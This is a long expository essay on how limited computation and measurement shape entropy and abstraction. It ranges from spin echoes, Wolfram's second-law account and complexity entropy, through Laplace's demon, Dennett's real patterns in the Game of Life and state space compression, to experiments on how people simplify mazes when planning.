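The experimenter lacked control, not computing power. The pulse is the same for every spin, and the experimenter doesn't need to calculate anything or know how fast any spin rotates. A perfect computer given only readings of the vanished total could not have found the order. An instrument that read every spin and the field around it would also have revealed the order, by showing how the two matched. In Jaynes's terms, an experimenter who can apply the pulse controls one more variable and should assign the spins a lower entropy.

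Real echoes fade, because the spins also disturb one another and drift into regions where the field differs. One pulse can't reverse those changes.

Reversing every molecule's velocity would make a gas retrace its path in the same way, but no known pulse does this, and small errors in the reversal would grow quickly. Each collision in air multiplies an error about 200 times, whereas spins that rotate independently do not magnify one another's errors. *How does the evolution become irreversible?* describes a simulated gas calculated to 15 significant figures. Even with that accuracy, the motion stays reversible for little more than two collisions per particle.

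### Wolfram's account of the second law

Stephen Wolfram gives computation a much larger role. In the Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, he rejects the usual assumption that randomness must enter a system from outside, through heat, disturbances or the unmeasured digits of its starting state. Rule 30 generates apparent randomness from a simple start without outside randomness. The rule and the starting row completely determine the output, but no known method finds the regularity from the output alone. Wolfram compares this to the digits of π.

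Stephen Wolfram's explanation of the second law is that molecular collisions are computationally irreducible and so hide the orderly starting state. An observer with limited computing power can't recover that state and therefore sees increasing disorder. Wolfram Science illustrates this with particles moving in a box under a cellular automaton rule. Their total energy stays constant but becomes more and more randomly distributed, so a paddle placed among them would extract less and less useful work.

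Computation is the only obstacle in such a simulation, since anyone can read every cell. But irreducibility is a weaker form of concealment than encryption. If a rule is reversible, as the laws of molecular motion are, an observer with the complete final state can run it backwards in about as many steps as it took to run forwards. The orderly start is then hidden only from an observer who can't compute that many steps. A good pseudorandom generator hides its seed even from observers who can compute for far longer than the generator runs. Hiding part of the final state may make recovering the start much harder, just as hiding some cells made it much harder for transformers to predict rule 30, but then measurement is again part of the obstacle.

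The account also requires the gas to have started in an orderly state. A reversible rule applied to a typical random-looking state produces other random-looking states, both forward and backward in time. The observer's limits can explain why such states look alike, but not why the past was more orderly than the present.

Albrecht and Phillips's estimate implies that even an observer with unlimited computing power would lose track of a real gas's molecules within one collision, so limited computation isn't needed to explain the gas's apparent randomness. Even for automata whose every cell is known, Shalizi and Moore doubt that computational difficulty fully explains why the systems are hard to understand. They say another reason is that the full microstate contains too much detail to be useful.

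### Thermodynamics with a limited number of operations

In *Complexity-constrained quantum thermodynamics*, Munson, Kothakonda and colleagues (2024) study how to erase a memory of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, with limited computation. Erasing the memory means setting every qubit to 0. Resetting one qubit takes a fixed amount of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An operation on two qubits, called a gate, takes no work, but the number of gates is limited.

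Suppose someone has scrambled 100 qubits from all zeros with a known sequence of gates. An observer who can apply the reverse sequence restores the zeros without doing any work. An observer who can't apply any gates has to reset all 100 qubits. An observer limited to r gates, too few to reverse the whole sequence, uses them to return as many qubits as possible to 0, then resets the rest.

The number it still has to reset is essentially the memory's complexity entropy. More exactly, Munson and colleagues consider every test that applies at most r gates and then checks whether some chosen qubits are all 0. The memory must pass with at least a stated probability η. The complexity entropy is the smallest value, over all such tests, of

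log₂ (2ʷ / probability of passing)

where w is the number of qubits left unchecked. They prove that, if all the gates come before the resets, the least number of resets lies between this entropy and the entropy minus log₂(1/η). For η = 0.9 the difference is only 0.15 bits.

Munson and colleagues also show how the complexity entropy changes when random gates scramble the memory. It stays at zero as long as the number of random gates is within the observer's budget of r gates, because the observer can undo them. After enough gates it rises to almost n, its maximum, although the ordinary entropy is still zero. They prove that this happens after roughly r⁵ gates, or 10¹⁵ when r is 1,000. They expect the change to happen at around r gates, but nobody has proved it.

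As in the spin echo, the right operations recover order from apparent disorder. Here, however, the observer may know exactly which operations are needed and still lack the computing power to carry them out.

The model assumes that all the qubits' states have the same energy, that resets use none of the computing budget, and that the scrambled state has no ordinary entropy. Munson and colleagues also extend the theory to qubits with unequal energies, which still interact only through the gates. A real gas starts from a state that nobody knows exactly, so its ordinary entropy is already high, and its complexity entropy can't be lower. A limit on computation therefore adds little to the entropy of a gas at equilibrium. It would matter a great deal for a gas prepared in an exactly known state. If each collision counted as one gate, an observer with a budget of 10¹⁸ gates could undo only about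 10⁻¹⁴ seconds of motion in a litre of the gas.

### Phases that are hard to recognise

A gas, a liquid and a magnet are different phases of matter, and people usually tell phases apart with simple measurements. In a magnet, for example, most atomic spins point the same way, so measuring their average direction identifies the phase. *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (Schuster, Kufel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some states belong to a definite phase that no efficient observer can recognise.

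Their classical example starts with a row of bits that are either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. This is an ordered phase, because distant bits always agree. The construction then adds one random bit for each original bit, divides the row into patches and scrambles each patch with a pseudorandom rule that only the designer knows. The order survives, since anyone who knows the rules can unscramble two distant patches and find that their original bits agree. Without the rules, an efficient observer can't tell samples of the row from coin tosses. The added random bits prevent the observer from learning from repeated patterns. If a patch has 400 bits, half of them random, the observer would typically need about 10³⁰ samples before the same pattern appeared twice in that patch.

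For quantum systems, the proof assumes that even quantum computers can't quickly solve learning with errors, a problem whose difficulty cryptographers already rely on. Under this assumption, the time needed to recognise a phase can grow exponentially with the correlation range, which is the greatest distance over which parts of the system influence one another's statistics. Known general methods also take exponential time, so they can't be fundamentally improved in the worst case.

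Repeated coarse-graining doesn't avoid the problem. One recent method takes something like a majority vote in each small region, then a vote among the results, and so on at larger scales. Schuster and colleagues explain that the votes are almost tied in their states, and that the margin shrinks exponentially as the correlation range grows, so amplifying it takes exponentially many operations.

These hidden phases differ from familiar materials because their quantum states arise naturally only if forces act on many particles at once, in groups about as large as the correlation length. Ordinary forces involve only a few particles, and it is not known whether they can produce a hidden phase. Physical arguments, though not proofs, suggest that for many phases the difficulty grows much more slowly. For instance, the average magnetization of a chain of spins near a phase transition should shrink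 only as a power of the correlation length, so a moderate number of measurements would still detect it.

The theorem applies to discrete symmetries, such as swapping every 0 with every 1. It doesn't cover a gas whose total energy is conserved, because energy conservation comes from a continuous symmetry. Scrambling within small regions can make a whole system look random if its symmetry is discrete, but not if it is continuous, because a conserved quantity such as energy or electric charge can't spread across the whole system in a few local steps.

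## Laplace's demon and the Game of Life: would an unlimited observer need abstractions?

Poor measurements and chaos limit how well an observer can predict a real gas before computing power does. An artificial world can remove those limits. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now called Laplace's demon, that knows the world's laws and complete present state and can calculate the whole future from them. Such a being is easy to imagine in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway, because every cell is visible and the only law is one short rule. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) used the Game of Life to ask whether the objects people see in it are real.

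### Gliders

The Game of Life runs on a square grid of cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell is off. The table shows what this rule does to a small pattern called a glider, with black squares marking the cells that are on.

| Tick 0 | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
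|---|---|---|---|---|
| □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

At tick 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell down and one to the right. The cells themselves never move, and by tick 8 the glider occupies none of the cells it occupied at tick 0.

An observer who knows about gliders can predict that a lone one will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right after 4,000 ticks, without applying the rule. The forecast fails if something gets in the way, such as an eater, a pattern that destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. The demon doesn't need either concept, because it can apply the rule to every cell and is always right.

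Such concepts can enormously reduce the computation needed for a prediction. Gliders, eaters and similar parts can form a working computer, and the writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would occupy about 10¹³ cells. Dennett imagines a machine of this kind playing chess against itself. Someone who recognises the game can often guess White's next move in their head. Calculating the move from the cells would mean following a few trillion of them for a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ cell updates.

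### What the Martians would miss

Ten years earlier, Dennett (1981) had considered the same question about people in *True Believers*. We usually predict people by treating them as rational agents who act on their beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. Robert Nozick objected that vastly more intelligent beings, perhaps from Mars, might not need it. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the ink marks on the ticker tape days in advance. If people have beliefs only because others find it useful to say so, then people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

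Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians didn't realise this, they would have missed a real pattern.

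He also imagined a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human, listening to her, predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that one of the two people in it will be carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success seems inexplicable to the Martian.

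This is a good argument that the pattern exists, but it doesn't show that the Martians need the pattern for prediction, since in Dennett's story they already predict everything. It's also unclear why they would miss it. An observer with unlimited computing power could rerun the afternoon with different traffic and find that the car nearly always arrives. In Life, a demon could start a 10-by-10 region in each of its 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, run the rule, and sort the starting states by whether a nearby glider survives. The resulting groups would be a coarse-graining found by brute force, and the demon would miss it only if it never asked which details made a difference.

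### Which patterns count as real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a set of 900-dot pictures that show five black bars with varying amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer.

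That clause means the test assumes an unbounded observer. The output of a pseudorandom generator passes easily, although no efficient observer can find its short description. Yet Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern". Having a short description and being recognizable go together in most everyday data, but not in pseudorandom data.

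Dennett discusses the effort of calculation when he compares two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer because he has time to place more bets. Dennett sees the same trade-off in science, for instance when engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. He concludes that two patterns can be equally real even when they lead to different predictions, and that the choice between them is practical. A demon needs no time or effort to calculate, so it lacks Jones's only reason for preferring the simpler pattern.

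One objection is that this leaves it unclear how real the patterns are. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as containing the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. Gliders pass, because a program that finds them needs little more than their four shapes in each of four directions. But a program that decrypts a novel is also short, even with the key written into it. Program length alone therefore doesn't separate patterns that observers can find from those they can't.

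Another difficulty is that people often can't say exactly which microstates a concept covers. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) makes this point about belief. It holds that such concepts are meaningful only in approximate theories, and that it is unfair to demand a definition that works in every possible state of the world. If so, a demon that knew the state of every particle in someone's brain might still find no exact answer to whether that person believed something. More computing power wouldn't help, because the difficulty would lie in the concept.

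In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross developed Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. Their version ties real patterns to what physically possible observers could compute. Laplace's demon is not such an observer, so gliders and beliefs can still be real even though the demon could manage without them. In a later chapter, *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman describes a real pattern as something indispensable to generalisations that predict, explain and extend to new cases.

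"Indispensably" is hard to apply here. Any laptop can run Life on a small grid cell by cell, so even a physically possible observer can often do without gliders. The criterion must therefore depend on how much computation a pattern saves as well as on what an observer can compute, and it needs a rule for how much saving is enough. Critics have questioned whether any version of it separates indispensable patterns from redundant ones. Some go further and argue that, because there are infinitely many ways to divide data into pattern and noise, either every pattern is real or none is.

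Ladyman himself warns against taking Life as a model of the real world. Real objects, unlike gliders, show up in more than one kind of data. Scientists accepted atoms, for instance, after completely different experiments gave matching values for the number of atoms in a sample. Life's cells are also its bottom level by definition, whereas physics has no agreed bottom level because its most fundamental theories are incomplete. It is therefore clear what a demon in Life would know, but much less clear what a complete list of facts about our world would include.

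### Logical omniscience and complete data

Laplace's demon combines two idealisations. It knows the microstate, and it knows everything that follows from what it knows.

Philosophers call the second of these logical omniscience. It arises in Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, where a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with their knowledge. Whatever follows logically from their knowledge is also true in all those situations, so they know that too. Someone who could read a 600-digit number and understood multiplication would automatically know its prime factors, which real people don't. In a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity, Scott Aaronson argued that a realistic account of knowledge has to consider how hard the consequences are to compute. Dennett's intentional stance starts from the same idealisation. He assumes that people believe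 everything their beliefs imply, then lowers his expectations as the case requires.

An observer that can run any finite computation instantly is still not quite logically omniscient. Suppose it wants to know whether a lone glider on an endless empty grid will ever die out. If it only applies the rule, tick after tick, it will never finish. If it notices that the same shape returns every four ticks, it can answer "never" immediately. A logically omniscient observer would know the answer without recognising the glider, but recognising it helps any observer whose calculations have to end, however fast they run.

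Logical omniscience doesn't supply missing data, either. Suppose someone fills a huge grid by switching each cell on with the same unknown probability, and every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand. An observer sees ten cells, of which seven are on, and has to forecast the starting state of a distant eleventh. The best forecast is

(7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3

no matter which seven were on. No further reasoning can improve it. The 1,024 possible observations fall into 11 groups according to how many cells are on, and that count is a sufficient summary, meaning that it keeps everything the data reveal about the eleventh cell. An observer with unlimited memory has no need to store the count, because it can keep all ten readings and add them up whenever it likes. The summary exists for every observer, but only one with limited memory or time gains by using it.

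Summaries like this can exist even when the data are complete. In Life, a single "on" cell with nothing around it turns off at the next tick and leaves no trace. A grid containing a glider and one distant stray cell is therefore identical, from the next tick onwards, to a grid containing only the glider. The demon could treat the two as one state without losing any predictive accuracy. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, discuss a general form of this idea, called a causal state, which groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for the future. Because this grouping discards only what is useless for prediction, it would merge the two grids but would not replace a chess-playing machine's trillions of cells with a position on a chessboard.

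### State space compression

To explain why anyone would discard useful details, we have to consider how much computation they require. Wolpert and colleagues do this in a framework called state space compression. An observer first decides what to predict, then chooses a way of summarising the microstate, a rule for updating the summary, and a way of reading the prediction from it. For example, the microstate of a flock of 1,000 birds consists of 6,000 numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. An observer who only wants to predict where the flock's centre will be might manage with 15 numbers, which give the centre, the flock's total momentum and its rough shape.

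In the simplest version, the best description is the one with the lowest value of

κ × computing cost + α × prediction error

where κ and α say how much the observer minds each. The cost includes measuring the system and working out the summary as well as running it.

An example from Life shows how the best description depends on κ. A grid of 100 by 100 cells contains one glider and some scattered debris, and the observer wants to know where the glider will be after 200 ticks, or whether it will have been destroyed. Updating every cell takes 10,000 × 200 = 2 million cell updates. Updating only the 1,000 cells nearest the glider's path takes 200,000, but occasionally misses debris that drifts in from outside. Treating the glider as an object that nothing will disturb takes almost no calculation. The error rates in the table are invented. Computation is measured in millions of cell updates,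 and α is 1.

| Description | Computing cost | Wrong forecasts | Total if κ = 0 | Total if κ = 0.05 | Total if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 2 | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Cells near the path | 0.2 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| The glider alone | about 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Three observers have the same data and the same question but different values of κ. The full description is best when κ is below about 0.011, the cells near the path are best from there up to 0.4, and the glider alone is best above 0.4.

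For an observer with unlimited computing power, no description is better than the full one. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016), which applies the framework to biology, notes that if accuracy were all that mattered, leaving the microstate uncompressed would be optimal. But other descriptions may be equally good. Wolpert and colleagues give the example of a partition that slides slowly through a cylinder at a known rate, with gas on both sides. Given the starting conditions, the partition's position is enough to calculate the temperature and pressure of both gases exactly. A demon could use that one number without losing accuracy, but it would have no reason to prefer it to the full description.

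The answer also depends on how one measures computing requirements. Wolpert and colleagues deliberately leave the measure open and consider several, including running time and program length. Many engineers count the variables, which can mislead because a slightly larger model may run faster if few of its variables affect one another. The framework defines the best description but doesn't provide a way to find it, and that search is often infeasible.

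### Cheaper, but not indispensable

The same issue came up in an online debate about natural abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share an abstraction, it is almost always because the minds are alike, for example in their senses, limits or goals. Its main example is a game on a 6 by 6 board where each square is black or white. The player moves a cursor, can change the colour of the square under it, and scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half.

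One program plays perfectly by listing what to do for each of the 72 combinations of square and colour. Another sorts the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and plays equally well with four cases. Training that penalised long programs would favour the second. Without that penalty, the player might never form the two categories. The categories save memory here but not necessarily time, since the long program can look up the right case directly.

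A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that a capable system could model the world without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, which would take exponentially more computation, or by learning from an enormous amount of extra data. It could also use abstractions that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. On this view, a system has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with limited computation and data.

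The essay had already said that an observer able to model every detail could do without abstractions, so the two sides agree about the demon. They disagree about observers with limited but different amounts of computing power. The defender expects these observers to share a discrete set of abstractions, with weaker systems using only part of it. He or she says that a lack of convergence among generally capable systems under different constraints would count strongly against the hypothesis. The defender's expectation requires that the same set of abstractions take the least computation to use across a wide range of computing power.

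The amount of computation that simulation requires doesn't guarantee this by itself. In the glider example, the best description changes twice at quite modest levels of computing power, and the networks trained on rule 54 appeared to switch to step-by-step simulation once they had enough computing power to do it. The defender's case is much stronger for a gas or a city, where no physical observer could have nearly enough computing power to make simulation worthwhile.

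### Other reasons to use abstractions

Prediction isn't the only use for an abstraction, and some of the others might matter even to a demon.

A demon that wanted to communicate would have to deal with listeners who lack its computing power. A person can use a short description like "A glider is heading for the bottom right corner", but not a list of 10,000 cells. The demon could avoid thinking in terms of gliders by simulating the listener's reaction to every possible sound and choosing one with the right effect. But it would then be manipulating the listener, without having to understand what either of them had said. Dennett points out that the Martian in his contest must already treat its human opponent as having beliefs in order to make a bet with them. He also argues that any being that observes, theorises and communicates must regard itself as having beliefs. If he is right, the Martians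 have the concept of belief even if they never apply it to people.

Goals can require abstractions too. A demon playing the 6-by-6 game has to know which squares are in the top half, because its score depends on that. *Abstractions are not Natural* compares this player with one that scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The two have the same senses and the same limits but would form different categories. This difference comes from what the observer wants, and unlimited computing power doesn't remove it. But some goals would require no categories, such as wanting each cell to be in one particular state.

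It is harder to tell whether a demon would need abstractions to explain events. Asked why a glider disappeared, it could recite the state of every cell at every tick. That answer would be complete, but it would not include what could have been different without saving the glider. "It ran into an eater" does include this, because it covers a great many starting positions at once. The demon can work out which positions those are, so it can give the general explanation if someone wants it, though doing so means coarse-graining the microstates. It is less clear whether the demon would ever want a general explanation for itself, since it can effortlessly look up any particular case.

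Finally, the demon could be part of the world it predicts. Suppose it is a machine made of n cells on a larger grid of N cells. The machine has at most 2ⁿ states and the grid has 2ᴺ, so the machine cannot have a separate state for each state of the grid. It must respond to many different grid states in the same way, and it will predict well only if the differences it ignores don't matter much. Poundstone's figure of 10¹³ cells for a self-reproducing computer suggests how much space even the working parts might take up. A demon built inside Life would have limited memory and, since its parts change only once per tick, limited speed, so it would need abstractions such as gliders for the same reason as any other bounded observer.

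## People planning through mazes: which details they leave out

People, like a demon built inside the Game of Life, have limited memory and speed. Psychologists can measure which details of a problem people ignore, then compare them with the details that a planner with limited resources ought to ignore.

The comparison usually comes from resource-rational analysis, which models human thinking as the best use of limited time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy for a situation as the one, among those a human brain can carry out, with the highest value of

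expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

For example, someone offered seven gambles might take the second because all its payoffs are above $5, without looking at the remaining five. One of those might be slightly better, but checking them could take more effort than the improvement is worth. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have mostly solved this optimisation problem for people, so they don't have to solve it in their heads.

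The formula resembles Wolpert and colleagues' trade-off between prediction error and computing cost, but psychologists can test whether people actually follow it.

### Choosing which obstacles to represent

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, applied the idea to people finding their way through mazes. In their model, a person plans with a construal, a simplified version of the maze that contains only some of its obstacles. The planner works out the best route through the simplified maze, then follows it in the real one. The value of a construal c is

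VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the best plan for a maze with only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step lowers U by 1, so keeping an obstacle in mind lowers VOR as much as taking one extra step.

The maze below has three obstacles, A, B and C. The planner starts at S and has to reach G, moving up, down, left or right.

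| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| Row 2 | B | · | · | A | · | · | · |
| Row 3 | S | · | · | A | · | · | G |
| Row 4 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| Row 5 | · | · | · | · | · | C | C |

The straight route would take six steps, but A blocks it. The shortest open route goes through row 4 and takes eight. A planner that leaves out A heads straight for G and pushes against A forever, because its plan contains no alternative. Each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before it, so pushing forever adds up to 100 and the eight-step route adds up to 7.7.

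| Construal | U | Obstacles held in mind | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B or C | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| B and C | −100 | 2 | −102 |
| A | −7.7 | 1 | −8.7 |
| A and either B or C | −7.7 | 2 | −9.7 |
| A, B and C | −7.7 | 3 | −10.7 |

A is the only obstacle in the best construal. Ho and colleagues assume that people choose a construal at random but strongly favour those with higher values, so each obstacle has some probability of being in the chosen construal. In this maze the probability is almost 1 for A and about 1 in 22,000 for each of the others.

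### What people noticed and remembered

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 161 people each moved a circle through 12 mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Each maze had seven obstacles and a fixed cross-shaped wall in the middle, and the whole maze was visible. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. When an obstacle's predicted probability was one standard deviation higher, its average rating was 0.13 higher. The result was similar in a second experiment with 162 people, in which the obstacles disappeared at the first move, so participants had to plan the route in advance.

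Because these ratings rely on people's impressions, Ho and colleagues also tested memory directly. They showed 78 people two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's predicted probability nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. In two further experiments, with 346 people in total, the obstacles stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them. The model predicted which ones people revealed and how long they looked at them.

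People might show these patterns without planning, simply because they remember whatever catches the eye or lies near their path. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed other participants the same mazes for the same length of time without asking them to plan. Another group followed a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had planned. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered.

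They also compared the model with ten rival predictors. Two came from search programs that encounter obstacles only as a side effect of trying out routes, and most of the others were distances, such as an obstacle's distance from the path. The table shows how much the fit, measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), worsened when they removed one predictor and kept the rest. A bigger number means the other predictors were less able to make up for the one removed.

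| Measure | Loss without the construal model | Largest loss without a rival | That rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 499 | 1,080 | Distance from the path taken |
| Awareness, planned in advance | 280 | 508 | Distance from the path taken |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | Distance from the path taken |
| Correct recall, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | Distance from the path taken |
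| Obstacles revealed, first set of mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance from the best path |

In the ordinary mazes, distance from the path taken was the stronger predictor of awareness. The "critical" mazes contained obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from it, and there the construal model predicted awareness much better than any rival. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people represent the obstacles that matter to their plans. But the results for ordinary mazes suggest that people also represent some obstacles simply because they pass by them.

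### Building the construal along the way

To find the best construal by Ho and colleagues' formula, a planner has to know how well each one would do in the real maze. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 construals, and the researchers' program planned a route for every one. A person who could do all this would not need to simplify the maze. The researchers used the program only to derive predictions and did not claim that people think this way.

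Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that needs less computation. Their planner starts with no movable obstacles in its construal and simulates following a route, checking each step against the visible maze. When the route hits an obstacle, the planner adds it to the construal and plans again from there. Obstacles it hasn't used for a while may fade from memory. In the three-obstacle maze, it would start along row 3, hit A after two steps and plan a detour. It would end up with the best construal, A alone, without evaluating B or C.

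This model predicted which obstacles people revealed with the mouse better than Ho and colleagues' model did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74. The two models predicted memory of obstacles almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

To separate the two models more clearly, Chen and colleagues asked people to predict which of five bins a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bin it landed in. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but these could change the result a great deal. By Ho and colleagues' standard, people should ignore the first kind and represent the second, but people remembered the first kind better. Their memories had a correlation of −0.65 with the older model's predictions and 0.84 with those of the just-in-time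 model, whose settings the researchers had fixed in an earlier experiment.

This result suggests that people keep details they come across while working out the outcome, not only those that affect it. The evidence is strongest for predicting a falling ball, a task Ho and colleagues had not designed their model for.

Chen and colleagues also calculated which method would be most efficient in 40 randomly generated mazes, using the score

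− length of the route − α × positions searched − β × obstacles represented

where α is the cost of searching and β the cost of memory. The just-in-time method was best for most combinations. Choosing the ideal construal in advance won only when searching was free and memory cheap. When searching was expensive and memory cheap, the best method was to include every obstacle from the start, probably because the planner then has to plan only once.

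A planner with little memory has reason to leave obstacles out. But finding out which ones to leave out also takes work, so a planner with little search time may do better to keep them. A planner with less computing power may therefore do best with a more detailed representation.

### The spread of attention

Visual attention also affects what people leave out. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' datasets and ran a new eye-tracking experiment. People who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, whether or not those mattered to the route. Their awareness matched Ho and colleagues' model more closely when most of the relevant obstacles lay on one side of the maze, where a single focus of attention could cover them.

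Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues therefore averaged the model's prediction for each obstacle with those for other obstacles within three squares. The averaged version predicted awareness better in all three datasets, although in the new experiment it did no better for mazes whose relevant obstacles were mostly on one side. This suggests that the number of obstacles represented is a poor measure of mental effort. A second obstacle may take little effort to represent if it is next to the first, and an irrelevant one may be hard to ignore if it is next to a relevant one.

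Two results are harder to reconcile with the model. In three mazes, people on average attended more to the wrong side. Participants also finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal, although they should have finished more slowly if that construal makes planning easier. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other influences, such as whether the relevant obstacles were all on one side, affected both speed and awareness. The task was also easy. Participants solved 95 percent of the mazes in under 20 seconds with little deviation from the best route, so a poor construal may have hardly hurt their performance.

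### Dividing a task into subgoals

People also simplify a journey by dividing it into stages. For example, someone going from work to the post office might first head for a café they know well, because the rest of the route is easy to plan from there. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) score a subgoal by adding the length of the resulting route to the running time of the method that finds it.

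The best subgoal can depend on the search method. Breadth-first search examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. On an open grid, up to 221 squares lie within ten steps of the start, but only 61 lie within five. A subgoal halfway to a goal ten steps away splits the task into two five-step searches, which together examine at most 122 squares. A planner that wanders at random does worse with the same subgoal, because it has to reach the halfway point first, when it might have reached the goal by another route.

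Correa and colleagues compared several methods on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. One method searched to a depth of one step, then started again with a limit of two steps, and so on. It favoured places that lie on many shortest routes, a property called betweenness centrality. Random wandering favoured places with many direct connections, which can be different places. For example, a village that is the only link between two clusters of villages may have only two roads, but every journey between the clusters passes through it.

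The researchers then taught 806 people to find their way around 30 of these networks, with 21 to 30 people on each, and asked which places they would use as subgoals. Among the models based on an ideal planner, the one with gradually deeper searches predicted the answers best, but betweenness centrality alone predicted them better.

Betweenness centrality depends only on the network, so an observer could calculate it without knowing anything about how people plan. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut for finding subgoals that save computation, and their comparison of search methods shows why such a shortcut would work. But the experiment doesn't show that people who searched differently would choose different subgoals. To find out, researchers would have to change how people search, or find people who already search differently, and test them on the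 same network.

### Capacity or goal?

The best construal under Ho and colleagues' formula depends on the goal as well as the planner's capacity. If the goal in the three-obstacle maze moves to the top left corner, only obstacle B is in the way, so the best construal changes from A to B even though the planner is the same.

One can vary the planner's capacity by multiplying the memory penalty |c| by a weight λ, where a larger λ represents a planner with less capacity. With the original goal, A alone remains the best construal for every λ between 0 and about 92. At λ = 0 there is no memory penalty and every construal that includes A is equally good, so even a planner with unlimited memory has no reason to prefer the complete maze.

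Capacity matters for obstacles that make only a small difference. Suppose two equally short routes lead from a square, the planner picks one at random at each attempt, and an obstacle it has left out blocks one of them. On average the planner bumps into the obstacle once before taking the open route, so including the obstacle saves one step. A planner with λ = 0.5 would include it and one with λ = 2 would not. More capacity therefore leads to more detail, but only until further detail stops improving the plan.

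None of these maze and falling-ball experiments tested this prediction by deliberately varying memory load, planning time or capacity. Ho and colleagues allowed more planning time when the obstacles disappeared at the first move, but the disappearance also changed the task. They list the effects of computational demands, time and other constraints among the open questions.

The closest evidence comes from differences between people. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that participants whose awareness spread more to neighbouring obstacles had sparser representations, meaning they were very aware of some obstacles and hardly aware of others. The magnitude of the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the three datasets. People given the same maze and goal can therefore differ in what they leave out, and these differences are partly consistent across kinds of maze. But the study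 did not measure working memory or planning ability separately, so the differences may come from people's style of attention rather than their capacity.

A direct test could have people plan routes through the same mazes with and without a list of digits to remember. If the model is right, the extra load should make people first leave out the obstacles that save the fewest steps when taken into account. If the load merely makes people forgetful, they should leave out important and unimportant obstacles alike.

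Even a positive result would support only a limited kind of dependence on computing power. In these experiments, every construal is a subset of the obstacles that the researchers drew. A planner with more capacity could choose a different subset, but in this task it could not replace obstacles with a new kind of concept.

### Costs chosen after the fact

Any behavior is optimal under some assumptions about how much effort thinking takes. If someone remembers B and C but not A, a researcher could say that A was especially hard to represent. Resource-rational analysis allows this, because its last step is to revise the assumed limits when predictions fail, then try again. Lieder and Griffiths present the analysis as a method for building models of the mind and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

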